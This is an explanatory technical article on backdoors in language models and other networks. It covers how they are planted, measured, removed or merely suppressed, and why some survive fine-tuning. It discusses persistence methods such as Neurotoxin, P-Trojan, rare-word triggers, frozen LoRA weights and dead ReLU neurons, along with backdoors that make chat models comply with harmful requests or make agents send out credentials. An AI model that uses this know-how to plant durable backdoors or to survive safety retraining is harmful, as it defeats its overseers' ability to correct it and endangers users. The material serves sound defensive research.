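# Backdoors that survive fine-tuning and unlearning, and the role of dead neurons

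## What a backdoor is, how it is removed, and how durability is measured

A backdoor is a behaviour that a neural network shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger. The trigger may be a word, a string of characters, an unusual sentence structure or, for a network that classifies images, a small patch of pixels. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) gave language models a harmless backdoor by training them to write "MY NAME IS BOB" after the three words "Toska Meraki Tartle". Given the opening of an article about gardening, such a model continues the article, but if the three words are added to the end of the opening, it writes "MY NAME IS BOB".

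Other people usually train a model further for their own purposes after its makers finish it. Some backdoors fade when this training doesn't use them, and others survive. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built a classifier of US street signs that mistook stop signs for speed limit signs when a special sticker was on them. They also retrained a backdoored US sign classifier to recognise Swedish signs, and the new classifier still did 25% worse on average when the trigger was in the picture. They required a backdoored network to be as accurate on ordinary test images as its user expects, so ordinary testing doesn't find the backdoor.

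An attacker plants a backdoor to make someone else's model misbehave when its input contains a trigger, for instance by complying with harmful requests it would normally refuse. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 doctored training documents were enough to make language models produce gibberish after a trigger, while 100 were too few. The 250 documents were enough for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest were trained on over twenty times more data without the trigger.

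Researchers also plant backdoors to create test cases. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a French-English model family with harmless language-switching triggers in its pretraining text, and reports that the largest model, with 24 billion parameters, switched language on about 99% of triggered inputs. *Apertus* (2025) describes adding a few benign examples to an open model's pretraining data to test whether the behaviour would survive later training stages that never reinforce it. Anthropic built its 2024 Sleeper Agents models for a similar purpose. A model's owner may also build in a secret prompt and response, called a fingerprint, to recognise copies of the model, and needs that fingerprint to be durable.

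### How training changes a network

A network's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a language model, that determine what it does with an input. Training adjusts them by gradient descent, in many small steps:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The gradient belongs to a loss, a number that is low when the network does well on the current batch of examples. For language models the usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). For each weight, the gradient is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up a little, so subtracting it brings the loss down. With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight of 0.80 whose gradient is 0.5 moves to 0.75. A weight whose gradient is zero stays at 0.80, and it stays there for as long as the gradient remains zero. Much of what follows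 about durable backdoors comes down to that second case. (Some training recipes add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step whatever its gradient.)

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, with the same update rule. In full fine-tuning every weight can move. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper version, low-rank adaptation, which freezes an original weight matrix W₀ and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product sits on top of it:

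W = W₀ + BA

Suppose W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, together they have 65,536 trainable weights. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) uses LoRA to remove backdoors from the language model Llama-2 7B, training 20 million of its 6.63 billion parameters, about 0.3%.

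Because LoRA freezes W₀, it can't erase a backdoor that sits in the original weights; it can only learn a BA that counteracts the backdoor. Hu and colleagues present it as a convenience that subtracting BA recovers W₀, but in this case doing so also restores the backdoor.

Gradient-based unlearning turns the same machinery against a behaviour. Its bluntest form, gradient ascent, flips the sign of the update, so that each step raises the loss on examples of the unwanted behaviour. In the account in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), this simply reverses the learning that put the behaviour there. Nothing in it protects the rest of the model, though, so researchers normally add a second term:

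total loss = retain loss − λ × forget loss

The retain loss is the average of −log p(correct answer) over clean data, and the forget loss is the average of −log p(backdoor answer) over triggered inputs. Unlearning minimises the retain loss minus λ times the forget loss, which lowers the retain loss and raises the forget loss. The coefficient λ sets the weight of the forget loss. Chapagain and colleagues set λ to 1 in the standard objective, while *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the coefficient on the retain loss instead, which has much the same effect. The benchmark *OpenUnlearning* (2025) calls this combination of losses GradDiff.

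The retain loss can't go below zero, but the forget loss can rise without limit. As the probability of the Bob sentence falls from 0.99 to 0.5, 0.01 and one in a million, −log p rises from 0.01 to 0.69, 4.6 and 13.8. Training therefore has no natural stopping point, as *Don’t Shift the Trigger* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) points out, and this is one source of gradient ascent's failures. Negative preference optimisation, a popular replacement, bounds the forget term.

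Bouger and colleagues left the three-word trigger in the text, followed it with the text's ordinary continuation, and trained with gradient descent rather than ascent, so that the model learned to ignore the trigger.

### Removal with and without the trigger

Either approach needs triggered inputs, so it only works if the defender knows the trigger, and often the defender doesn't. Removing a backdoor when the trigger is known is therefore a different problem from removing one when it is unknown, and results on one are weak evidence about the other.

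A defender who doesn't know the trigger can only train on clean data and hope that this disrupts the backdoor as a side effect. The loss never measures how the model responds to a trigger such as "Toska Meraki Tartle", because those words never appear in a batch. A defender who knows the trigger, or has guessed it, can include it in the batch and train against the behaviour directly.

Bouger and colleagues put eight backdoors into each of several models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, then trained for 20 steps on web text in which one sample in a hundred contained one chosen trigger, defused as above. This was enough to suppress the targeted backdoor. A control run on the same kind of text without triggers left the trigger rates (the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behaviour appears) almost unchanged. The control shows that not just any training would have suppressed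 the backdoor, although 20 steps is a short run and longer clean training does weaken some backdoors.

In the same experiments, removing the backdoor that switched Llama 3.1 8B's output to German also disabled the one for French, which the removal data did not include. Removing backdoors of other kinds, however, left those that produced fixed sentences about Bob and Alice at nearly full strength. All eight triggers were sequences of three rare words, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore that pattern, which would make the result look better than it is.

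Guessing the trigger is itself a hard problem. Chapagain and colleagues grouped the training examples by similarity, treated small, tight clusters as suspect, and estimated the trigger from the words those examples had in common. They didn't test the estimates separately, so their results cover detection and repair together. The method also needs the training data. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who trained a few hundred backdoored language models as a benchmark, argue that a defender shouldn't count on having it, since the attacker may have deleted the evidence or the defender may work somewhere else. They do assume that the defender knows what the backdoor is for, because otherwise any instruction the model obeys, such as a request to answer in Spanish, would look like a trigger.

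Even under those conditions, a standard method that follows the model's gradients to build a prompt never recovered the planted trigger, though it found other strings that produced the same bad behaviour. A different method, which scans the model's vocabulary and scores each token partly by how much it changes the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusals, recovered the trigger 42% of the time. The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) had already noted that a reverse-engineered trigger often differs from the original, and that retraining on the wrong one lowers the trigger rate less.

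### Measuring durability

Researchers often call the trigger rate the attack success rate. To measure it for the Bob backdoor, Bouger and colleagues took 1,000 texts held out from training, appended the trigger, let the model write 25 tokens and searched for the exact sentence. An exact search favours the defender, because a model that wrote "MY NAME IS ROB" would count as free of the backdoor.

Durability is the trigger rate after N steps of later training. Souly and colleagues gave the open model Pythia, at 6.9 billion parameters, a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. Once the trigger rate was close to 100%, they continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. They did this for three versions of the backdoor that differed only in how the doctored samples were spread through training. All three weakened, at different speeds. One version's trigger rate fell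 faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps, so a test at a single N could have ranked those two either way. With only three curves to compare, Souly and colleagues draw no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last.

They also tracked how the models behaved on inputs with no trigger and on inputs with a similar but incorrect trigger. Without these checks, a model that had started writing German on every input would seem to have a very durable backdoor.

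A trigger can also lower a model's accuracy without a backdoor, so a repaired model should be compared with one that never had a backdoor. Chapagain and colleagues tested a trigger that rewrites film reviews into a rare sentence structure. A Llama-2 model trained only on clean reviews classified just 79% of the rewritten reviews correctly, so a repaired model that also scores 79% has no backdoor effect left to remove.

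A model with random weights has a trigger rate of zero, and so does one that training has ruined, so *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) counts a backdoor as gone only if the model's ability is above a set minimum. *TARE* also shows that the accuracy a backdoored model loses during removal, which is the figure usually reported, often can't be attributed to removing the backdoor. It tested eight removal methods on image classifiers and on a twin of each classifier, trained from the same recipe but without a working backdoor. On the best-known attack, seven of the methods lowered the twin's accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points, and for two of these the twin lost more than the backdoored model did. The eighth method ruined most of the twins. The loss also depends on the amount of clean data available: one pruning method lowered a twin's accuracy by 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data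 and by 0.28 points with all of it.

Evaluating language models requires the same care. In the experiments of Bouger and colleagues, Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 74.7 to 70.0 when the backdoors were added. Removing the Bob backdoor left the score at 69.8, and the control run on clean text left it at 69.9. Someone who compared only the original and repaired models would attribute a loss of nearly five points to removing the backdoor, although almost all of it occurred before the removal.

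### Suppression and removal

When the trigger rate is near zero and the model still works, the backdoor may have been removed, meaning that the weights no longer hold it. It may also only be suppressed, in which case the behaviour doesn't show but returns easily.

A single neuron can show the difference. Suppose it outputs max(0, 2t − 1), where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not, and the backdoor fires when the output is positive. The output is 1 with the trigger and 0 without it. If unlearning changes the −1 to −3, the output with the trigger becomes max(0, 2 − 3) = 0, and the trigger rate falls to zero. But the weight of 2, which responds to the trigger, hasn't changed, so restoring the −1 brings the backdoor back. If unlearning had changed the 2 to 0 instead, resetting the other number to −1 would do nothing. In experiments on small networks, *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) found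 that restoring one saved number partly brought back a silenced output, though not in networks whose inner layers had been free to adapt. The experiments leave open whether large language models behave the same way.

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that never used some of its rules. The models soon stopped using those rules in their output, but their internal representations of the rules stayed intact for orders of magnitude more steps, and they could still make use of the rules when they appeared in input text. The time until the models stopped producing the rules was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time until they lost the representations was inversely proportional to its square, so halving the learning rate doubles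 the first and quadruples the second. An output test run between these two points would wrongly suggest that the models had forgotten the rules.

Many unlearning methods seem to stop at that halfway point. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied twelve of them to image classifiers that had to forget one class, such as birds, and then put the original model's bird features back into a middle layer. Most of the models recognised birds again. For one method, accuracy on birds rose from 0% after unlearning to 100%, while for a method that resets whole layers it stayed at 0%. The test may be too severe, because it also restored bird recognition in a model retrained from its pretrained starting point without birds. Some of what the test picks up is therefore general visual knowledge that unlearning never changed.

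Erased knowledge can also return without anyone trying to recover it. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that small networks regained erased knowledge during fine-tuning on unrelated data. Their weights moved along the same line as during the erasure, which random drift would not explain.

The most direct test of whether a backdoor has been removed is how quickly it comes back. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) took image classifiers that five removal methods had brought down to very low trigger rates and retrained them briefly on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger. The backdoors returned within five passes over the data, with an average recovery of about 82% and 85% for two of the strongest methods. Because any network can learn a backdoor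 from enough triggered examples, Min and colleagues also retrained models that had never had one, and the trigger rate in those models stayed low. It also stayed low in one group of repaired models, whose defenders had known the real trigger and trained the models on it with the correct labels.

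## Why later training misses some backdoors and erases others

Fine-tuning on clean data never trains against a backdoor directly, but it changes weights that the backdoor depends on. Whether the backdoor survives depends on how those changes, which serve the new task, happen to affect it. Basic calculus gives a good estimate of that effect for a single training step.

### The inner-product rule

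Let the backdoor loss be the average of −log p(backdoor answer) over triggered inputs, which is low when the backdoor works well. Nobody computes this loss during ordinary fine-tuning, but it still has a gradient, g_b. When the weights change slightly, the backdoor loss changes by roughly the sum, over all the weights, of each weight's gradient times its change. Fine-tuning on clean data changes the weights by −η g_c, where η is the learning rate and g_c is the gradient of the clean loss. Putting the two together gives

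change in backdoor loss ≈ −η (g_b · g_c)

The dot is the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. The formula leaves out terms that shrink with the square of the learning rate. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) used it in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* to explain why fine-tuning can overwrite a backdoor.

Suppose a network has only two weights, the backdoor gradient is (2, 0) and the learning rate is 0.01. The backdoor loss starts at 0.10, so the model gives the backdoor answer a probability of about 90.5%.

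| Clean gradient | Inner product with (2, 0) | Change in backdoor loss | Probability of the backdoor answer after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | 0 | 0 | 90.5% |
| (1, 3) | 2 | −0.02 | 92.3% |
| (−1, 3) | −2 | +0.02 | 88.7% |

A product of zero leaves the backdoor unchanged, a positive product strengthens it, and a negative product weakens it. The second weight changes most in all three cases, by 0.03, but this has no effect on the backdoor because the backdoor loss doesn't depend on that weight. So a small update in the wrong direction can weaken a backdoor that a much larger update would leave unchanged.

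If the gradients in the last row stayed the same for 100 steps, the backdoor loss would reach 2.10 and the probability would fall to about 12%. In practice, the gradients change as the weights move. With (1, 3), they must change, because otherwise the backdoor loss would drop below zero after five steps, and −log p can't be negative. The backdoor gradient also shrinks as the backdoor gets stronger. For a one-token answer, the gradient with respect to the model's output scores is roughly proportional to 1 − p, so it is about a hundred times smaller at p = 0.999 than at p = 0.9. A very strong backdoor therefore weakens slowly at first, even when the product is negative.

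### How ordinary backdoors fare

For ordinary backdoors, the inner product does seem to be negative. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured it in three coding agents, which are language models that edit and run code. A short comment in the code made the agents send a file of credentials to an attacker. Zhan and colleagues divided the inner product by the length of the backdoor gradient, which gives the component of the clean gradient along the backdoor gradient, and called the result gradient compatibility. It was −0.121 for the 3-billion-parameter model, −0.079 for the 7-billion-parameter model and −0.135 for the 30-billion-parameter model. After 3,000 steps of fine-tuning on clean coding sessions, their trigger rates had fallen from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7%, respectively. The model with the least negative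 value kept the most of its backdoor, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

They then made many variants of one backdoored model to vary compatibility and strength separately, as far as possible. Among variants of similar strength, those with higher compatibility generally kept higher trigger rates. Strength also mattered, since with compatibility held very close to zero, the weakest variants ended with a trigger rate of 23% and the strongest with up to 95%. The trigger rate before fine-tuning is a poor guide to strength because it can't go above 100%, while the backdoor loss can keep falling. Even with a loss of about 0.00002 before fine-tuning, the ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model saw its trigger rate fall by four fifths.

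The variants with compatibility near zero also show that a rule about the first step can be a poor guide to the result after 3,000 steps. So does a second experiment, in which Zhan and colleagues trained the backdoored models further to raise both strength and compatibility. Compatibility became slightly positive in all three models, so by the rule the first clean step should have helped the backdoor. After fine-tuning, the trigger rates were 21%, 74% and 37%, well above those of the ordinary backdoors but well below 100%. The largest model had the highest strength and compatibility, yet it kept only half as much of its backdoor as the middle one. The rule is better at ranking versions of one model than at predicting how much of a backdoor will remain.

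More training sometimes does little to remove a backdoor, perhaps because the model already fits its training examples closely. The clean gradient is then near zero, and so is its inner product with any other gradient. Fresh examples make the clean gradient large again. Zhan and colleagues found that another 3,100 steps on the same coding sessions lowered the trigger rate of the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model only from 20% to 17%. They then trained two copies of the model from a point near the end of that run. The copy that stayed on the old sessions had a trigger rate of 16% after 800 steps, while the copy that switched to fresh ones reached 2% after 3,100. The comparison is rough because the run on fresh sessions was longer and those sessions were failed attempts at their tasks.

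Ordinary backdoors also tended to fade in other experiments, with many exceptions. In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini Nano, a small Google model with 1.8 billion parameters, to write code containing a fixed encryption key when it saw a particular request. After further fine-tuning on ordinary coding examples, no part of the key appeared in the output. An exact match is a strict test, but the model's perplexity on the planted answer (roughly the number of tokens it was choosing between at each point) also rose from nearly 1 to more than 750, so little of the association seems to have remained in its behaviour.

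*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports 115 experiments on backdoored agents built from the model Qwen3-8B. Further training, which also installed a second backdoor known to the defender, erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In 15 cases the original backdoor persisted, in 10 it weakened, and in 19 its trigger set off a different action, which the second backdoor made possible. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the original backdoor never persisted. The model wrote the same phrase whenever it recognised a trigger of a given type, so the two backdoors probably relied on many of the same weights, and training one strongly affected the other.

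### Why a product of zero may not last

The inner product of the clean and backdoor gradients can be zero on the first step and nonzero later. Suppose the clean loss is 3w₂ + w₁w₂ and both weights start at zero. The clean gradient is (w₂, 3 + w₁), which starts at (0, 3), so its inner product with a backdoor gradient of (2, 0) is zero. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first step moves w₂ to −0.03. The clean gradient becomes (−0.03, 3), and the next step raises w₁ slightly. If the backdoor gradient stays at (2, 0), the backdoor loss rises by about 0.03 after 10 steps and by about 0.11, roughly four times as much, after 20.

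Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove a result of this kind in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* for behaviour learned in safety training, such as a chat model's refusal of harmful requests. They assume that the model starts where the loss for that behaviour is lowest. The loss then rises with the square of the distance that the weights move in the few directions that matter to the behaviour. That distance grows with the square of training time, as in the toy example, so early in training the loss rises at least as fast as the fourth power of time. The proof applies only if the new task's loss curves in a way that couples the two sets of weights, as the term w₁w₂ does above.

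The theorem is about safeguards, but the same geometry applies to any behaviour stored in the weights. In a model with billions of weights, the gradients of two unrelated tasks are likely to be nearly perpendicular at first. That alone doesn't protect a backdoor for thousands of training steps, because lasting protection requires something that keeps the gradient at exactly zero.

### Unseen tokens

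The simplest example is in the input embeddings. A language model first looks up each input token in a table with one row of numbers per token. If a token never occurs in the fine-tuning data, its row has no effect on the clean loss, and its gradient is exactly zero at every step.

Early attacks on language models used rare words as triggers so that fine-tuning would be less likely to erase the backdoor. Kurita and colleagues backdoored BERT, a 2018 language model, with strings such as "cf" and "mn", and expected a common word like "the" to lose its effect during fine-tuning. Their strongest version still made the model label negative reviews containing a trigger as positive 100% of the time after someone else fine-tuned it on film reviews. Raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 reduced this to 65%.

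The higher learning rate can't have done this by moving the rows of tokens that weren't in the data. But the inner product is a sum over all the weights, and an unseen token's row accounts for only a few of them. The layers above turn that row into an answer, and training on clean data updates those layers at every step. If they change enough, the row no longer has the same effect, even though it is intact.

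Kurita and colleagues handled the rest of the network by penalising negative inner products while they planted the backdoor. In a harsher test with the higher learning rate and smaller batches, a backdoor planted by plain training kept a trigger rate of 39.5%. The penalty raised this to 50.5%. Combining it with specially chosen embeddings for the trigger words raised the rate to 63.1%, which still left more than a third of the triggered reviews unaffected.

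The zero gradient itself also depends on some details of the model and its training. Many smaller language models save memory by using one table for both input and output. At the output, the model compares its internal state h with every row of the table to work out how likely each token is to come next. The gradient for the row of a token that isn't the correct next one is

p(token) × h

The gradient isn't zero for any token, because training lowers the scores of all the wrong answers, including tokens that never appear in the data. The model may give a rare trigger a probability of one in a million, which makes its gradient tiny. But Adam, a widely used optimiser, rescales each weight's updates by the recent size of its gradients, so a tiny gradient that keeps pointing the same way can still move a weight at close to the normal speed. Kurita and colleagues didn't have this problem because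 their fine-tuned models output a label instead of a word.

Weight decay also shrinks a row that has no gradient, but the effect is small in a short fine-tuning run and large in a very long one. In its usual form, it multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay rate. Kurita and colleagues tried a decay rate of 0.00001, and the trigger rate stayed at 100%. At their learning rate, however, this shrinks a weight by only about one part in a million over 5,000 steps, too little to show whether decay can remove a backdoor. With a decay rate of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0003, which are typical of pretraining, decay would remove about 95% of an unused weight in 100,000 steps.

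Finally, a rare word can be made of common tokens. Language models split unfamiliar words into pieces, and the pieces of "Tartle", for instance, may appear often in ordinary text.

### Frozen weights

LoRA also keeps the original weights W₀ fixed, but the added matrices B and A can still counteract a backdoor stored in W₀. The inner-product rule still applies, with the sum taken over the entries of B and A, and this sum can be nonzero.

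LoRA can change connections that full fine-tuning would leave unchanged. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, an ordinary feature x and a trigger feature t that is zero on all clean data, and its weight on t is 2. Under full fine-tuning, the gradient for that weight is proportional to t, so it is always zero. Under LoRA, suppose B is a single number that starts at 0 and A starts with the random values (0.5, 0.4). Clean data trains B through x. If B reaches −3, then BA is (−1.5, −1.2), and the neuron's effective weight on t falls from 2 to 0.8, although t was zero throughout training. With different random values in A, the same training could have made the weight larger. A's entry for t has no gradient on clean data, but its random starting value is nonzero, so changing B also changes the effective weight on t.

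The effect of later training also depends on where the backdoor is stored. Lin and colleagues planted theirs with LoRA, so it was initially in the added matrices. Further fine-tuning of those matrices could overwrite the backdoor, whereas training a new pair could only counteract it. They don't specify which they did, so their result shows that the behaviour disappeared, but not that the backdoor was gone from the weights.

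### Using weights that clean data rarely changes

Without an exact zero, a backdoor can still last longer if it depends mostly on weights that clean training changes little. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data and a server averages their updates. An attacker who controls a few devices for a limited time wants the backdoor to outlast their participation. A small share of the weights accounts for most of the size of a typical update, so Neurotoxin keeps the backdoor out of the weights that honest devices have recently changed most. In terms of the rule, this removes the largest terms from the inner product and leaves many small ones. In most tests, the backdoors lasted two to five times as long as ordinary ones. In a next-word prediction model, the trigger rate stayed above 50%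 for 67 rounds of honest training, compared with 11 for the ordinary backdoor, but the backdoor eventually faded as the small terms added up. Random noise added by the server shortened the life of Neurotoxin's backdoors from 70 rounds to 41, a proportionally larger drop than the one from 17 to 13 for ordinary backdoors. This makes sense if Neurotoxin's advantage came from using weights that otherwise hardly moved, since the noise moves every weight.

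The trigger can also affect the overlap, as Cao, Cao and Chen (2024) found in *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections*. They gave chat models a backdoor that made them comply with harmful requests, then realigned them by fine-tuning on refusals of harmful requests without the trigger. With a trigger of three short words, the trigger rate of Llama-2 13B fell from 97% to 24% after three passes over the realignment data, and to 7% after five. With several lines of Shakespeare placed around the request as the trigger, the rate fell from 99% to 93% after three passes, 91% after five and 72% after seven.

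Cao and colleagues explain this by comparing the model's activations (the outputs of its neurons) for a harmful request with and without the trigger. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In layer 20 of Llama-2 7B, the similarity was 0.87 with the short words as the trigger and 0.46 with the long passage. With a short trigger, the model processes the triggered request much like the plain one, so training it to refuse the plain request also affects the triggered one.

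The inner-product rule makes this more precise. If a layer multiplies an incoming vector of activations a by a weight matrix, and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the gradient for the matrix is δ times a transposed. For a single token position in each input, the inner product of the backdoor and clean gradients for that layer is then

(δ_b · δ_c) × (a_b · a_c)

The first factor tends to be negative when one loss favours compliance and the other refusal. The second factor measures how similar the incoming activations are, and it scales the erosion. If the activation vectors were of equal length and nothing else differed, lowering the similarity from 0.87 to 0.46 would nearly halve the erosion in that layer's output matrix. If the similarity were zero, the product would be zero. A dead neuron, which outputs zero on every input in the clean dataset, makes the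 product exactly zero for the weights on its outgoing connections.

The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but not conclusive. Cao and colleagues measured both similarity and durability, but they didn't vary similarity while keeping the trigger's length the same. They also mixed 1,000 or 600 benign examples into the data for the short triggers and only 400 for the long ones, so length wasn't the only difference. Even with a long trigger, the Shakespeare backdoor in the 7B model fell to 25% after seven passes of realignment.

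### When clean training helps the backdoor

When the product is positive, each step on clean data strengthens the backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack called P-Trojan that is designed to achieve this. The attacker picks a target task that later users are likely to care about, then searches for a trigger whose backdoor gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the clean task. Fine-tuning that keeps the model good at the task should then also preserve the backdoor.

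The researchers tested P-Trojan on three small models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. The target task was to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, and the trigger made the model reply that it couldn't answer. They first fine-tuned the backdoored models on clean film reviews, as a user might do to remove a backdoor, and then on school maths problems and short programming tasks. P-Trojan's trigger rate was 100% in all three models after the first round, and 99% or 100% after the second. When they reversed the two rounds in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the final rate was 98%. A version that targeted the maths problems instead of the reviews also stayed at 100%.

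Cui and colleagues report that earlier methods lose 50% to 70% of their effectiveness, but their detailed results vary far more. The trigger rate of an ordinary rare-word backdoor in Llama fell from 87% to 4% after training on the film reviews and to 2% after the other tasks. In the larger Qwen model, it fell from 46% to zero. Another method, which edits the weights directly instead of training on doctored data, lost almost nothing in two of the three models, though its initial trigger rate was only around 50%. Cui and colleagues measure persistence as the final trigger rate divided by the initial one, so this weak backdoor scores about as well as P-Trojan.

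The figures of 99% and above also depend on what the later training contains. In the second round, Cui and colleagues mixed clean film reviews in with the maths and programming, a common way to stop a model from forgetting an earlier task. When they left the reviews out, P-Trojan's trigger rate in the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell to 67%, and the model's accuracy on reviews fell to 81%. Freezing part of the model instead kept the trigger rate at 100%, but the model then solved fewer than 10% of the programming tasks, compared with 46% without freezing. So the attacker doesn't need to know the later tasks, but P-Trojan works best when the user maintains the model's performance on the task the attacker chose. The mathematical argument for P-Trojan likewise assumes that the loss on that task doesn't rise. It also includes a penalty that grows with the square of how far the weights move, so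 even perfect alignment doesn't guarantee that the backdoor will survive a large change.

In the smallest model, the similarity between backdoor and clean gradients was 0.60 for P-Trojan and 0.20 for the ordinary backdoor. Both are positive, so by the rule clean training should have helped both, but the ordinary backdoor fell from 100% to 70% after the clean reviews. The likely explanation is that Cui and colleagues didn't measure the product in the rule. They compared gradients with respect to the outputs of the model's last layer, not its weights, and their method does so before the backdoor is in the model. Their number may help in choosing a trigger even if it doesn't show whether a clean step will strengthen or weaken the finished backdoor.

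Zhan and colleagues adapted P-Trojan to their 7-billion-parameter coding agent, where it helped much less. After clean fine-tuning, its trigger rate was 52%, compared with 40% for an ordinary backdoor in the same test. That test used an earlier data split in which some coding sessions appeared in more than one stage, and ordinary backdoors lasted longer there than in the main experiments. The agent's task was also much more varied than sorting film reviews into two groups, so a single trigger may not be able to match the gradient of everything the model later learns.

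## How a ReLU neuron dies and what its death protects

ReLU, the activation function max(0, z), is a common source of exactly zero gradients. It passes positive values and turns negative ones into zero. On a given input, a ReLU neuron is either active or silent, and when it is silent, all its weights have zero gradient.

### The gradients of a silent neuron

The neuron first computes its pre-activation, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias:

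z = w · x + b

Its output is h = max(0, z), and an outgoing weight v carries that output to the next layer. To keep the mathematics short, let the whole network be this one neuron, with output y = vh, and let δ be the rate at which the loss rises with y. The chain rule then gives

gradient for v = δ × h

gradient for w = δ × v × s × x

gradient for b = δ × v × s

where s is the slope of ReLU, which is 1 if z is positive and 0 if z is negative. When z is negative, h and s are both zero, so all three gradients are zero however large the error is. (At exactly z = 0 ReLU has a corner instead of a slope, and software normally uses zero.) The neuron also passes no gradient down to the layers before it.

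One training example that activates a ReLU neuron is enough to give it a gradient. *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks* (Wu, Şimşek and Ged, 2025) expresses a neuron's gradient in a network with one hidden layer as a sum over the training examples. Examples that activate the neuron are weighted by the activation function's slope on the positive side, and the others by its slope on the negative side. ReLU's slope on the negative side is zero, so a neuron that no training example activates has no gradient. It is dead on that dataset but may be active on other inputs.

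A neuron with w = (1, 1), b = −3 and v = 2 is active when its two inputs add up to more than 3. A clean input of (0.5, 1) gives a pre-activation of −1.5, so the output is zero and w, b and v don't update, however many times training repeats the example. If the trigger produces the input (2, 2), the pre-activation is 1 and the output is 2, which stands for the backdoor behaviour.

### What the zero gradient protects

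A neuron that is dead on every possible input contributes nothing to the output, so it can't carry a backdoor. A backdoor neuron has to be alive on the trigger to work, and to last it has to be dead on the data people use to remove it. The example neuron meets both conditions if that data is clean.

It fails the first one if the defender knows the trigger. Suppose the defender trains on (2, 2) with a target output of 0, a loss of half the squared error and a learning rate of 0.1. The error is 2, so δ is 2, and a single step has this effect:

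| | Before | Gradient | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | (1, 1) | 2 × 2 × (2, 2) = (8, 8) | (0.2, 0.2) |
| b | −3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | −3.4 |
| v | 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 1.8 |

The pre-activation on the trigger is now 0.4 + 0.4 − 3.4 = −2.6, so the neuron is dead on the trigger too. If someone later retrains it on the trigger with a target of 2, the error is large but every gradient is zero. Retraining therefore can't restore the backdoor, for the same reason that clean fine-tuning couldn't remove it.

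Whether the neuron dies depends on the size of the step. Each step on the trigger multiplies the neuron's positive pre-activation by 1 − 9ηv², where η is the learning rate and 9 is 2² + 2² + 1, from the two inputs and the bias. With v = 2, the pre-activation becomes negative only if the learning rate is above 1/36, or about 0.028. At a learning rate of 0.01, it falls from 1 to 0.64, then to 0.41, and approaches zero without crossing it. After ten steps the output on the trigger is about 0.03, and most tests would count the backdoor as gone. But the neuron is still slightly active, and one retraining step at the same learning rate with a target of 2 raises the output to 0.7. Two repaired models can therefore both have a trigger rate of zero even though the backdoor returns much faster in one of them.

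Death can also preserve what is left of a backdoor. With a learning rate of 0.05, one unlearning step gives w = (0.6, 0.6), b = −3.2 and v = 1.9. The neuron is now dead on (2, 2), so its gradient there is zero and more unlearning on that trigger changes nothing. But an input of (3, 3) still produces an output of 0.76, so the defender has suppressed the backdoor without removing it. A variant of the trigger or a later change in the layers below could produce that input.

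If someone retrains a real network on triggered examples, the network can learn the backdoor again through its active neurons, even though the dead neuron stays dead. One neuron's death therefore prevents only that neuron from relearning the backdoor.

### How neurons die

Some neurons are dead from the start. Liu (2026), in *Training dynamics of A Single ReLU Neuron*, trained a network with one hidden neuron to copy the ReLU function on inputs between −1 and 1. When the starting bias was below −1, the neuron output zero on every input, and the network never did better than a constant guess. A neuron with a good starting bias could still die from a large training step. In one setting, it learned the task perfectly at a learning rate of 0.2 but died at 0.4.

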